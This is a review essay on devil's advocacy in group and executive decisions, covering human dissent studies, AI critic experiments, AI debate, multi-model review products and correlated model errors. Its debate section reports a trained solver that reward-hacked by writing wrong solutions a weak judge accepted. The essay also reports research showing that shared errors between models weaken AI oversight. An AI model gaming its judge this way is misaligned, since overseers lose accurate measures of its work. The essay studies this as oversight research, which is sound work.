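Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups deciding whether to persist with a losing investment. Escalation of commitment means continuing with a failing course of action or putting even more into it. The study again used groups of three with similar or differing preferences, some with an assigned devil's advocate. Over several decisions about dividing money between two alternatives, escalation fell in groups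 that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

This is hard to reconcile with the last row of Nemeth's table, where an official role cancelled out the effect of a sincere belief. The difference may be that Nemeth's script kept the dissenter arguing for all eight rounds. In an ordinary group, a lone dissenter may give up after the first vote, and a formal role could keep them arguing. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. A devil's advocate might therefore be most useful to the chief executive after the purchase, when growth has disappointed and someone proposes investing another $50 million.

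### Why the two lines of research seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different comparison groups. The management scholars compared devil's advocacy with an expert's plan, consensus or free discussion, while Nemeth compared it with authentic dissent. An assigned critic can be better than easy agreement and worse than a real opponent, so both sets of results could be right.

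But this doesn't explain why Nemeth's participants responded to a devil's advocate by defending their first view, while the managers studied by Schweiger and colleagues said they had re-examined their assumptions. The managers were describing their own thinking, and people who have just completed a procedure designed to make them reconsider may well say they did even if they didn't. Nemeth's team coded what participants wrote, which is probably a better measure of private thought. Still, independent judges also rated the plans from the 1986 conflict groups more highly, which self-deception can't explain.

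The measured outcomes also differed. A group can produce a sound plan without much original thinking if the critique gets it to drop a bad assumption. In Nemeth's second experiment, participants listed as many solutions as they could. A long list would be more useful to an executive considering what else to do with the money than to one who needs to know whether the target's revenue figures are accurate.

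The form of the criticism may also have mattered. In many of the management experiments, nobody played a role in front of the participants. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for instance, Schwenk (1984) delivered the critique in writing or on videotape. When a colleague announces that she is playing devil's advocate, listeners immediately wonder whether she believes her objections, but a reader can judge a written objection on its merits without asking that. Fjermestad also found that results varied with whether participants took an active or a passive part. This suggests that an assigned critic should give the executive a written critique with evidence the executive can check, instead of playing the opponent in a meeting.

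Recent work hasn't settled whether devil's advocacy improves group decisions. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) states flatly that it does, but the paper's own research, on 1,481 people, developed a questionnaire about who tends to take up the role and didn't test whether the role works. The claim that authentic dissent beats assigned dissent is fairly well supported, since Schulz-Hardt's team found it with a different design. The stronger claim, that a devil's advocate makes people more entrenched, deserves less confidence because it rests mainly on one of Nemeth's experiments.

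### From student groups to boards

Fjermestad notes that most of the experimental groups consisted of students, while practising managers took part in the cases and field studies. This makes the experiments with managers described above important, and their results generally agree. But managers may use criticism differently from students. Simko cites a 1986 study in which managers who thought aloud about a business case began planning sooner than students and asked for less specific information. If managers settle on a plan earlier, a critic who sees only the finished proposal may have less chance of changing it.

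The tasks are a bigger limitation. Simko points out that a group can exhaust a typical case in a few hours, and its members don't have to work together afterward. In the case experiments, judges rated the plans, so the results don't show whether the plans would have made money. The researchers also supplied the information, as Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged about their own work, but real strategists have to work out what they need to know and where to find it. In an acquisition, much of a critic's value could come from asking for a document that the builder left out.

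Students also had little reason to protect a favourite plan, since their bonuses didn't depend on the result and they hadn't spent months telling investors about it. Fjermestad observes that leadership is clearly present in the case and field studies but missing from the experiments. The groups in the consensus comparisons decided together, so no single member could listen to the devil's advocate and then overrule everyone. The experiments give a board reasonable grounds to expect better plans from structured criticism when its members are still willing to change their minds, but very little evidence about whether it helps when a chief executive has already chosen the company she wants to buy.

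## Experiments with AI critics in group decisions

An AI critic avoids some of the problems of appointing a human one. It has no career to protect, so colleagues can't punish it for objecting, and it can step in as soon as a group starts to agree. But everyone in the group knows it was told to object, and in Nemeth's experiments that knowledge made identical arguments less effective. Three experiments have put a single AI critic among people. The effects on decisions ranged from almost nothing to a large improvement, and people didn't always like the critic that helped them most.

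### A critic of another AI system's advice

Chiang, Lu and colleagues made the first of these attempts in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (2024). They had found earlier that groups follow AI recommendations, including wrong ones, more often than individuals do. A useful critic would reduce over-reliance (following wrong recommendations) without increasing under-reliance (rejecting correct ones).

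In one experiment, 350 people recruited online worked in 120 groups of two or three. Each group considered eight criminal defendants from a real data set and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and voted. The majority vote was the group's decision. RiskComp was the builder, though it gave only a recommendation and no argument. The group was the decider, and the critic was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

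The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a weakness by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. It was correct on 66% of test cases overall, but on only 48% of cases involving defendants of the excluded kind, which is slightly worse than chance. Participants practised on eight cases beforehand and learned how RiskComp had done on each, but none of these cases involved such a defendant, so participants had no warning of the weakness.

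The critic argued against RiskComp's prediction in some groups and against the majority's initial prediction in others. A static version posted three short objections when the discussion began and nothing afterwards. An interactive version checked whether each message analysed the case and agreed with the prediction the critic opposed. If so, it challenged the writer's reasoning. The remaining groups had no critic.

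Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. Groups with this critic scored 0.135 standard deviations higher than groups without a critic (p = 0.047). Since each prediction is either right or wrong, that is at most about half an extra correct answer per group over eight cases. The researchers compared four kinds of critic with the same control groups, so a single result just under the 0.05 threshold is weak evidence.

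The improvement also came mostly on defendants similar to those in RiskComp's training data, where groups needed a critic least. No version significantly reduced over-reliance, although it tended to be lower with the interactive ones. The static critic of RiskComp seemed to make groups a little more willing to follow RiskComp when it was right (p = 0.062), perhaps because they could see that the critic's objections were weak.

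At least one group got the right question from the static critic, which was "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The model was biased, but the members had no way to find out. The critic couldn't tell them because the researchers had given it RiskComp's predictions but nothing about the training data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a critic with that information might do better. An AI critic of an acquisition would have the same problem if it were given the recommendation to buy but not the customer contracts.

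The critic of RiskComp also opposed every recommendation, right or wrong. As with the critics in the earlier arithmetic who always find a fatal flaw, the group could not judge a recommendation from the mere fact that the critic objected. Any benefit had to come from the content of the objections or from the discussion they started. Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than groups without a critic. In the chat logs, interactive critics sometimes asked particular members for their opinions, corrected a misreading of a defendant's age and pressed people to state their assumptions. A good chairperson does much of this too, so the benefit may not have depended on anyone arguing the opposite side.

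The critic of the majority had little effect on how well groups used RiskComp's advice. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments may not have been good enough to change a majority's mind, or that members may have lost confidence and become less willing to talk when the critic attacked their own view. Discussions were indeed shorter than when the interactive critic attacked RiskComp. Only 17 groups had the interactive critic of the majority, compared with 28 for the interactive critic of RiskComp, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Still, this is the more worrying result for the acquisition example, because a chief executive usually wants criticism of her own plan, which is much harder for her to doubt than a machine's advice.

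### A junior employee against three seniors

In many groups, someone already disagrees but has good reasons to keep quiet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI critic could help that person. They divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. Each group decided by text chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire.

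Both decisions offered a safe option, an ambitious one and an unattractive compromise. The seniors' instructions stressed stability, so they built the case for the safe option. The junior's instructions stressed the need to make an impression with a bold choice, so the junior started out opposed to the safe option. The group formally made the decisions, but the seniors outnumbered the junior.

The seniors also controlled part of the junior's pay. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter paper, reports that seniors expected 20,000 won and the junior expected 15,000, plus another 5,000 if the seniors approved of the junior's contribution. Everyone received 20,000. The earlier paper covers 12 groups whose psychological safety scores with the AI match those of half the groups in the 2026 study, so it is probably an early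 report of the same data and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument to the emerging consensus after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other 12 it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior knew about this channel, and the researchers kept the ordinary counterarguments so that the seniors couldn't tell whether an objection came from GPT-4o or from the junior.

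Afterwards, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the juniors' average ratings.

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Had influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
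| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

With counterarguments alone, juniors felt less marginalised and considerably more satisfied, but no more comfortable expressing their opinions. One junior said that the AI's dissent meant they were no longer the only one who stood out. Another said that it made the atmosphere more fluid and led them to reconsider the seniors' view. The second comment suggests that a junior may be more satisfied because they came round to the seniors' view, rather than because the seniors listened.

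Relaying the junior's dissent had mixed results at best. Juniors with the private channel typed more in the public chat, averaging about 709 characters compared with 578 for juniors without AI, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They sent no more messages, and they did worse than juniors without AI on every rating in the table.

The main reason seems to be that seniors ignored the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them told the researchers. A junior loses nothing when the seniors ignore an objection the AI came up with, but a junior who secretly supplied the objection has to watch three superiors dismiss it and can't complain without revealing whose it was. One junior had expected an opinion to get more recognition when the AI presented it, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

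The disguise also hid the fact that a member of the group believed the objection, which was the best reason to take it seriously. The system made authentic dissent look assigned, the opposite of what Nemeth's work would recommend. The problem was worse because seniors noticed that the AI's position shifted whenever the consensus did, so they already regarded it as contrary by design when it passed on a sincere objection.

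The juniors also had practical problems. They had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and then wait for its next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on. One thought the paraphrase sounded too formal, and another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender edit the message and choose when it appears. That would help with all of these problems, but it wouldn't make the seniors read the message.

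About 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. The tasks had no correct answer, so the seniors may have been right, but the AI evidently did little to shift power towards the junior. Lee and colleagues make a more promising suggestion, which is to require each member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the group votes. Seniors could still dismiss an objection in one sentence, but they would at least have to respond to it. The patrons of a candidate for sainthood faced a stricter version of this rule.

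Only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI, and each rating in the table comes from one survey question, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The secrecy was also unrealistic, because seniors in a real company would probably hear about the channel and start guessing which objections were the junior's. Their guesses could be worse for the junior than speaking openly, but might also lead the seniors to take the AI's messages more seriously.

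### Groups that agree too early

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a much larger effect on decisions. Their 138 groups of three strangers each had to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Every candidate had ten ratings in areas such as teaching and publications, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All group members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not.

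Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each, but only one of A's four was visible to everyone. Before the discussion, one member's information favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C. So all three members were builders, each starting with a case for a different candidate, and they were also the deciders. Each voted separately at the end, and the group succeeded only if all three chose A.

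The AI played devil's advocate only some of the time. It worked as follows:

1. When a member posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message.
2. The devil's advocate score went up if members were agreeing quickly, without objections or a look at the alternatives. It went down if they were already arguing, had no concrete proposal yet or had recently received a similar message.
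3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the corresponding message in fewer than 75 words. A devil's advocate message named the group's current favourite, picked a rival and gave strong reasons for the rival.
4. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system discarded the draft and started again with the updated conversation.

The researchers tested two versions. In one, each member had an AI whose messages nobody else could see. In the other, a single AI addressed the whole group.

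| | No AI | Private AI for each member | One AI for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Privately held ratings of the best candidate that members shared, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Members who received a summary | – | 98% | 100% |
| Members who received a nudge | – | 22% | 59% |
| Members who received a devil's advocate message | – | 56% | 76% |

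An improvement from 32.6% to 56.5% is impressive for chats that typically lasted less than eight minutes. But we can't tell how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because the researchers never tested it separately from the summaries and nudges. Comparing groups that got a devil's advocate message with groups that didn't wouldn't tell us either. The system sent the message to groups that were agreeing quickly, and those groups probably differed from the others in ways that affected their success.

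The summaries may well account for most of the effect. They reached almost everyone, and the sample summary in the AI's instructions listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had received so far. The best candidate was defined as the one with the most exceptional ratings, so a summary in this format gave a running score. Acquisition decisions have no equivalent score, because counting a company's strengths isn't enough to decide whether to buy it.

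The AI had another advantage, because the shared version's instructions listed which member held information on which criteria. It didn't have the candidates' ratings, but it could ask the right person about funding or teaching. An assistant in a company's board meeting wouldn't normally be told that the finance director has seen the retention figures and the head of sales hasn't.

The measure of success also requires a unanimous vote for the best candidate, so some groups without AI may have given that candidate two votes and still counted as failures. The odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with either version of the AI as without it, and members wrote almost 60% more messages expressing agreement on a choice. The increase in agreement is surprising because the system includes a tool to discourage hasty agreement. Perhaps members found it easier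 to commit once they had answered an objection, or perhaps the summaries settled the argument.

Better information sharing doesn't explain the whole effect either. Members shared significantly more of what they alone knew about the best candidate when one AI addressed the group, but not when each had a private AI, although both versions did equally well. In 15 groups without AI, all three members had seen enough by the end to identify A as the best candidate, but only 9 of these groups voted for A unanimously. With private AIs, 10 of 12 such groups did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the AI's help came after members had shared the facts.

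*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a larger experiment with a similar task, in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator drew out the least active members, and groups shared more information, but their final decisions were not significantly better. Human facilitators didn't improve the decisions either.

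Córdova and colleagues think their combination of three interventions may explain the difference. Their AI was also newer, and every one of their groups started with a member whose own information pointed to the right answer. Schulz-Hardt's team found that real disagreement makes groups search for information more evenly, so the AI may have been supporting dissent that already existed. It might help less on a board whose members all favour the same bad acquisition.

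### Better decisions and lower ratings

In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest. Their members gave it an average of 4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 in groups with the static critic of RiskComp. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort or discord, as structured conflict had in some of the older experiments.

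An explanation more favorable to the critic is that it made people more realistic. RiskComp was right about only 56% of the defendants from whom the researchers drew the eight cases. These were hard predictions, so a group that gave itself 4.4 out of 5 was probably overconfident. Members who had spent the session answering objections may have had a better idea of how little they knew. The study can't separate this effect from irritation, which some participants clearly felt. They mocked the critic when it repeated itself or asked about facts that weren't in the file, and one complained that there was "no time to rethink" a defendant with 19 earlier offences.

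In the study by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, juniors were happier when the AI supplied counterarguments, even though the seniors still mostly got the decisions they wanted. A company that chose its AI critic by surveying employees might keep this one and drop the one that improved accuracy. Developers who tune a chatbot on user ratings can make the same mistake, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Kompella's advice to track disagreement as well as usefulness would help, though a company would learn more by checking whether the disagreements were correct.

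However, an AI critic may be able to improve a group's decisions without being disliked. Córdova's team found no significant difference between groups with and without AI in how members rated the discussion or the effort it took. Their system commented only when its score was high enough, avoided repeating itself and mixed its objections with summaries that people found helpful. Participants preferred the shared AI to the private one, and some disliked that each member was getting different messages. Since the two versions were equally accurate, a board could choose the shared one without losing anything the experiment measured.

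### Deciders with a stake in the answer

An AI critic can make disagreement socially easier, but so far it has done so mainly by making dissenters feel less alone. The juniors in Lee's study felt less alone when the AI objected too, but not more comfortable expressing their own opinions. If the head of risk has doubts about an acquisition, an AI that raises other doubts first may make hers less conspicuous, but the same people will still decide her bonus.

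Software should be better than a human critic at timing objections, because it can watch for hasty agreement throughout a meeting, while a human critic is also trying to follow the argument. But none of these experiments compared a well-timed objection with the same objection made at a fixed point. Lee's AI spoke every eight messages and Córdova's spoke only when it had a reason to, but the two studies differed in so many other ways that comparing them tells us little about timing.

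An AI critic can also prompt people to share what they know, as the shared version of Córdova's system did, but it can't supply facts that neither it nor the group has. The critic that asked about bias in RiskComp needed the training data. For the acquisition, access to the target's records is therefore at least as important as the quality of the critic's arguments.

None of the participants had much to gain from a particular answer. Those who predicted reoffending or chose a professor earned a bonus for being correct. The seniors in Lee's experiment were told to favour stability but lost no money if the group took a risk. They still ignored the AI, even though the researchers had given them that preference only an hour earlier. A chief executive who has already announced her interest in a company has far more reason to ignore an AI critic.

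An executive with her own chatbot also has more ways to do so. She can rewrite the critic's instructions, switch it off or ask it to try again, none of which participants could do. No participant had formal authority to overrule the rest of the group, and none had to live with the result. An experiment closer to her situation would pay one member a bonus if the group approves the purchase, let that member write the critic's prompt and make the final decision, and compare the outcome with that of groups in which somebody else controls the critic.

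## When AI systems are both builder and critic

In the experiments with AI critics, people still argued with each other before they decided. Some products now leave the whole argument to AI systems, and the chief executive sees only the result. This is cheap and quick, but a critic that runs on the same model as the builder, or a similar one, may miss the same flaws.

### The arrangements on offer

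The simplest arrangement uses one model twice. The executive asks a chatbot to write the case for the acquisition, then opens a new session and tells the same chatbot to attack that case. However, the builder and the critic then have the same training.

Using two models may remove some of this overlap. Microsoft offers two versions of this approach in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog, describes a feature called Critique, in which OpenAI's GPT researches and drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Claude checks the sources, looks for gaps and requires a citation for each key claim, then produces an improved report.

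This makes Critique more like an editor than an opponent. If Claude detects that the growth forecast is based on a press release, it can replace the sentence containing the forecast, and the executive may never learn how weak the original case was. She gets one report instead of a case and a list of objections, so she can't weigh the objections against the case.

The other feature, Model Council, preserves more of the disagreement. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and Microsoft adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Neither model has to argue against the other, so if both recommend the acquisition, the executive will read that two leading models agree.

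Microsoft tested its own product, Critique, on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks, with GPT-5.2 grading the results. Critique scored higher than Researcher using a single model, by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The post gives no score for drafts that GPT both wrote and reviewed, so the improvement may have come from a second pass rather than a second model.

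Engelland (2026), in *AI as executive advisor*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, recommends a panel of AI personas designed to disagree. His example comes from a colleague, Zafar Khan, who built one persona, "Adrian Vance", with the outlook of a chief technology officer and another, "Elara Hunt", with that of a chief financial officer. Khan asked both about Eaton's $9.5 billion acquisition of a thermal management company. Adrian explained why someone would want to own the cooling equipment that AI computing needs, while Elara questioned whether the deal made financial sense.

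An executive who read both would probably ask better questions than one who read either alone. Some of the benefit may come from the personas' different sources, since Adrian draws on engineering post-mortems and Elara on earnings transcripts and securities filings. Two personas that run on one model and use the same file would add much less to each other's analysis. A panel designed to disagree, like any critic that always objects, can help only through the content of its arguments.

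Engelland presents no test of whether such panels improve decisions. He blames the Delaware earnout case on the lack of any mechanism for disagreement, but he also reports that the chief executive turned to ChatGPT after the company's head of corporate development had warned him against the plan.

### Debate before a judge

Researchers have tested AI debate much more thoroughly than the other designs. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It relies on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

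Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Two copies of a model that could read the story debated for three rounds, each arguing for a different answer, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time, and the judge questioned it.

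| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

In consultancy, the judge is in the position of an executive questioning a chatbot that is making the case for an acquisition she is considering. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate after consultancy, where the builder argued alone, but more accurate after debate, where it faced an equally persuasive opponent.

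Debate had an important advantage with the stories because a debater could quote a passage that its opponent had left out. Debate could similarly help an executive who hasn't read the target's customer contracts, if both AI systems have read them. But if she already has all the relevant documents and still can't tell whether the forecast is sound, a debate has less to reveal.

### Newer results with human and AI judges

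Later studies tested debate under harder conditions, and people generally still benefited, though by less. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream scientific views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Debate helped sceptics of the scientific consensus less, although it did reduce their overconfidence. Debate therefore helped most when people's general views already favoured the right answer, which is discouraging for a chief executive who starts out wrong about a deal.

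In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 human judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They balanced each group so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

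Even 57.6% is only a little better than chance. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, so some of its improvement could have come from people who were guessing both times. Participants who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate did better, and were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of those who read debates. An executive who still feels unsure after a debate should probably not treat the view she leans towards as established.

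AI judges did worse. Given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this could have been chance (p = 0.068), and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already gets most answers right has little to gain from a debate, and a skilful argument for the wrong side can lead it to change a correct answer.

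*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation of when a critic helps. In the experiments, a strong model answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the same model in a second role said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was correct.

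Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A model can therefore usefully criticize its own work, at least when the answer can be checked and the critic is free to agree.

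The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked the answer much less often after hearing from the critic, treating the objection as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Still, their result suggests that a critic's value to the executive may depend partly on whether she opens the spreadsheet when it tells her that the retention figures leave out customers on short contracts.

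In the same study, one independent critique provided most of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so the executive may not need to stage a long debate.

### Critics that learn to win

A critic can also learn to persuade the judge without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind, the solver, on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution, and training favoured those it accepted. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly.

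The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. When an answer key replaced the judge, the solver's best accuracy was 77.3%.

In early runs, however, the critic won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer objections, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50–150 words, which cut some explanations that might have helped. A company that rates its AI critic by how often executives accept its objections could create the same incentive.

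Most of the debate experiments assigned each AI system a side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that debaters were more persuasive when their side matched what they already believed. This loosely resembles Nemeth's results on assigned and authentic dissent, although her participants knew whether the dissenter was playing a role. The executive could ask a model for its own verdict on the acquisition before assigning it a side, so that she at least knows which of the two arguments it would be making only because it was told to.

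### Project Vend's AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI critic with real authority over an AI builder. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an AI called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling things below cost. For the second phase, the companies added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts and giveaways.

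Claudius requested lenient treatment for customers, and the manager, Seymour Cash, decided whether to allow it. Seymour Cash was therefore both critic and decider, and it wrote in one message that every financial decision needed its approval. It approved roughly 89% of these requests and rejected more than a hundred.

Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and unlike discounts, these gave up the whole price of an item. The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager.

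Some customers presumably deserved refunds, so an 89% approval rate doesn't prove that the manager was too soft. An engineer's proposed contract is a better illustration. Under it, the shop would buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager called the price lock "Brilliant!", and both AI systems were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

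According to Anthropic, the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. Anthropic also suspects that training the model to be helpful made it behave in business like a friend who wants to be nice. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic didn't report a trial with a different model as manager. The manager's instructions may also have caused some of the trouble, since more forceful prompts later fixed some of its faults. Its job also included pushing for sales targets, which is different from looking for mistakes.

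Procedures worked better than supervision. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes. Claudius could also now see what the shop had paid for each item, which gave it a reason to refuse offers below that amount, with or without a manager. Newer models arrived during the same period, so we can't say exactly how much each change contributed.

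### Shared errors

Suppose an acquisition proposal contains 100 flaws. The AI builder misses 20 of them, and the critic misses 30 of the 100. The number that both miss depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones.

| | Critic misses, of the 20 the builder missed | Critic misses, of the 80 the builder caught | Critic's total misses | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 6 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
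| Shared errors | 16 | 14 | 30 | 16 |

If the builder misses 20% of flaws and a critic with unrelated errors misses 30%, then 6% of flaws get past both (0.20 × 0.30). Another critic may also miss 30% overall but share enough of the builder's errors to miss 80% of what the builder missed, in which case 16% get past both (0.20 × 0.80). Testing each critic alone wouldn't reveal this difference. A critic that misses half of all flaws, but whose errors are unrelated to the builder's, lets 10% through, so it can be a better choice than the more accurate critic with shared errors.

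Different models appear to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both missed. The rate was 97% for two related models from Meta. It was more than 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although the two have no publicly stated link. Choosing a critic from a different company evidently doesn't guarantee independence. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

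*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for chance agreement and also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. AI judges in the study gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This could affect Microsoft's claim that Critique beat the best rival system by 7 points, because a GPT model graded a report that GPT had drafted against one from a system running on Claude. But Claude had also revised GPT's draft, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict.

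*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among models can solve the problem. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was correct on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting could not identify which one.

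These percentages measure how often models agree when both are wrong. The executive instead needs an estimate of the 80% in the table, which is how often the critic is wrong when the builder is. Two models could rarely fail together but give the same wrong answer whenever they did. High agreement is a separate danger because, when both models fail, she sees two matching reports and no sign of trouble.

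To measure how often the critic catches flaws the builder misses, a company could plant known flaws in old proposals and record which ones each system misses. This takes more work than it seems because only the flaws the builder misses count. If the builder misses 20% of them, the company must plant about 250 to get 50 that count.

### Models that give in to each other

Models that start with different views may still end up agreeing. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate and then let them discuss it in groups of three. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the group had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 53.8% of the time.

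Copies in the minority changed their answers even when they were right. Correct copies gave up their answers more often (25.8%) than incorrect copies accepted the right one (17.7%), even though the correct copies had been more confident. Requiring a consensus also lowered the groups' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies were acting as judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic with an assigned side would change its position as easily. But the result is a reason for the executive to collect each model's verdict before that model reads the others.

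In mixed groups of seven, drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In groups of seven identical models, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop may have been due to chance. In the mixed groups, a mistaken minority was more likely to correct itself than a correct minority was to abandon its answer. However, the researchers also gave the models in the mixed groups different personas, so the benefit may not have come entirely from using different models.

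### What several AI advisers do to a person

The executive may also give in to a panel of AI advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied 348 people in Japan who predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right on 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

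Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. The researchers chose advisers that often disagreed, but all were trained on the same data, and participants didn't always follow the majority.

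When participants in the income task had the right answer, they kept it only 21% of the time on average if all three advisers were wrong, but 60% of the time if one adviser agreed with them. A single dissenting adviser can therefore substantially reduce over-reliance.

However, the dissenter also made participants less likely to accept correct advice. When participants were wrong and the panel was right, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous, but only 46% of the time if one adviser dissented. An executive who adds a persona that always objects would likewise lose some good advice. With five advisers, participants still improved when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. Some participants said disagreement among the advisers was confusing.

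In a separate condition, the researchers gave the three advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone, but this didn't significantly change accuracy in any task. Adrian and Elara's faces and voices may make them more pleasant to consult, but any improvement in decisions will more likely come from what they read.

### Choosing a different model, different evidence or a person

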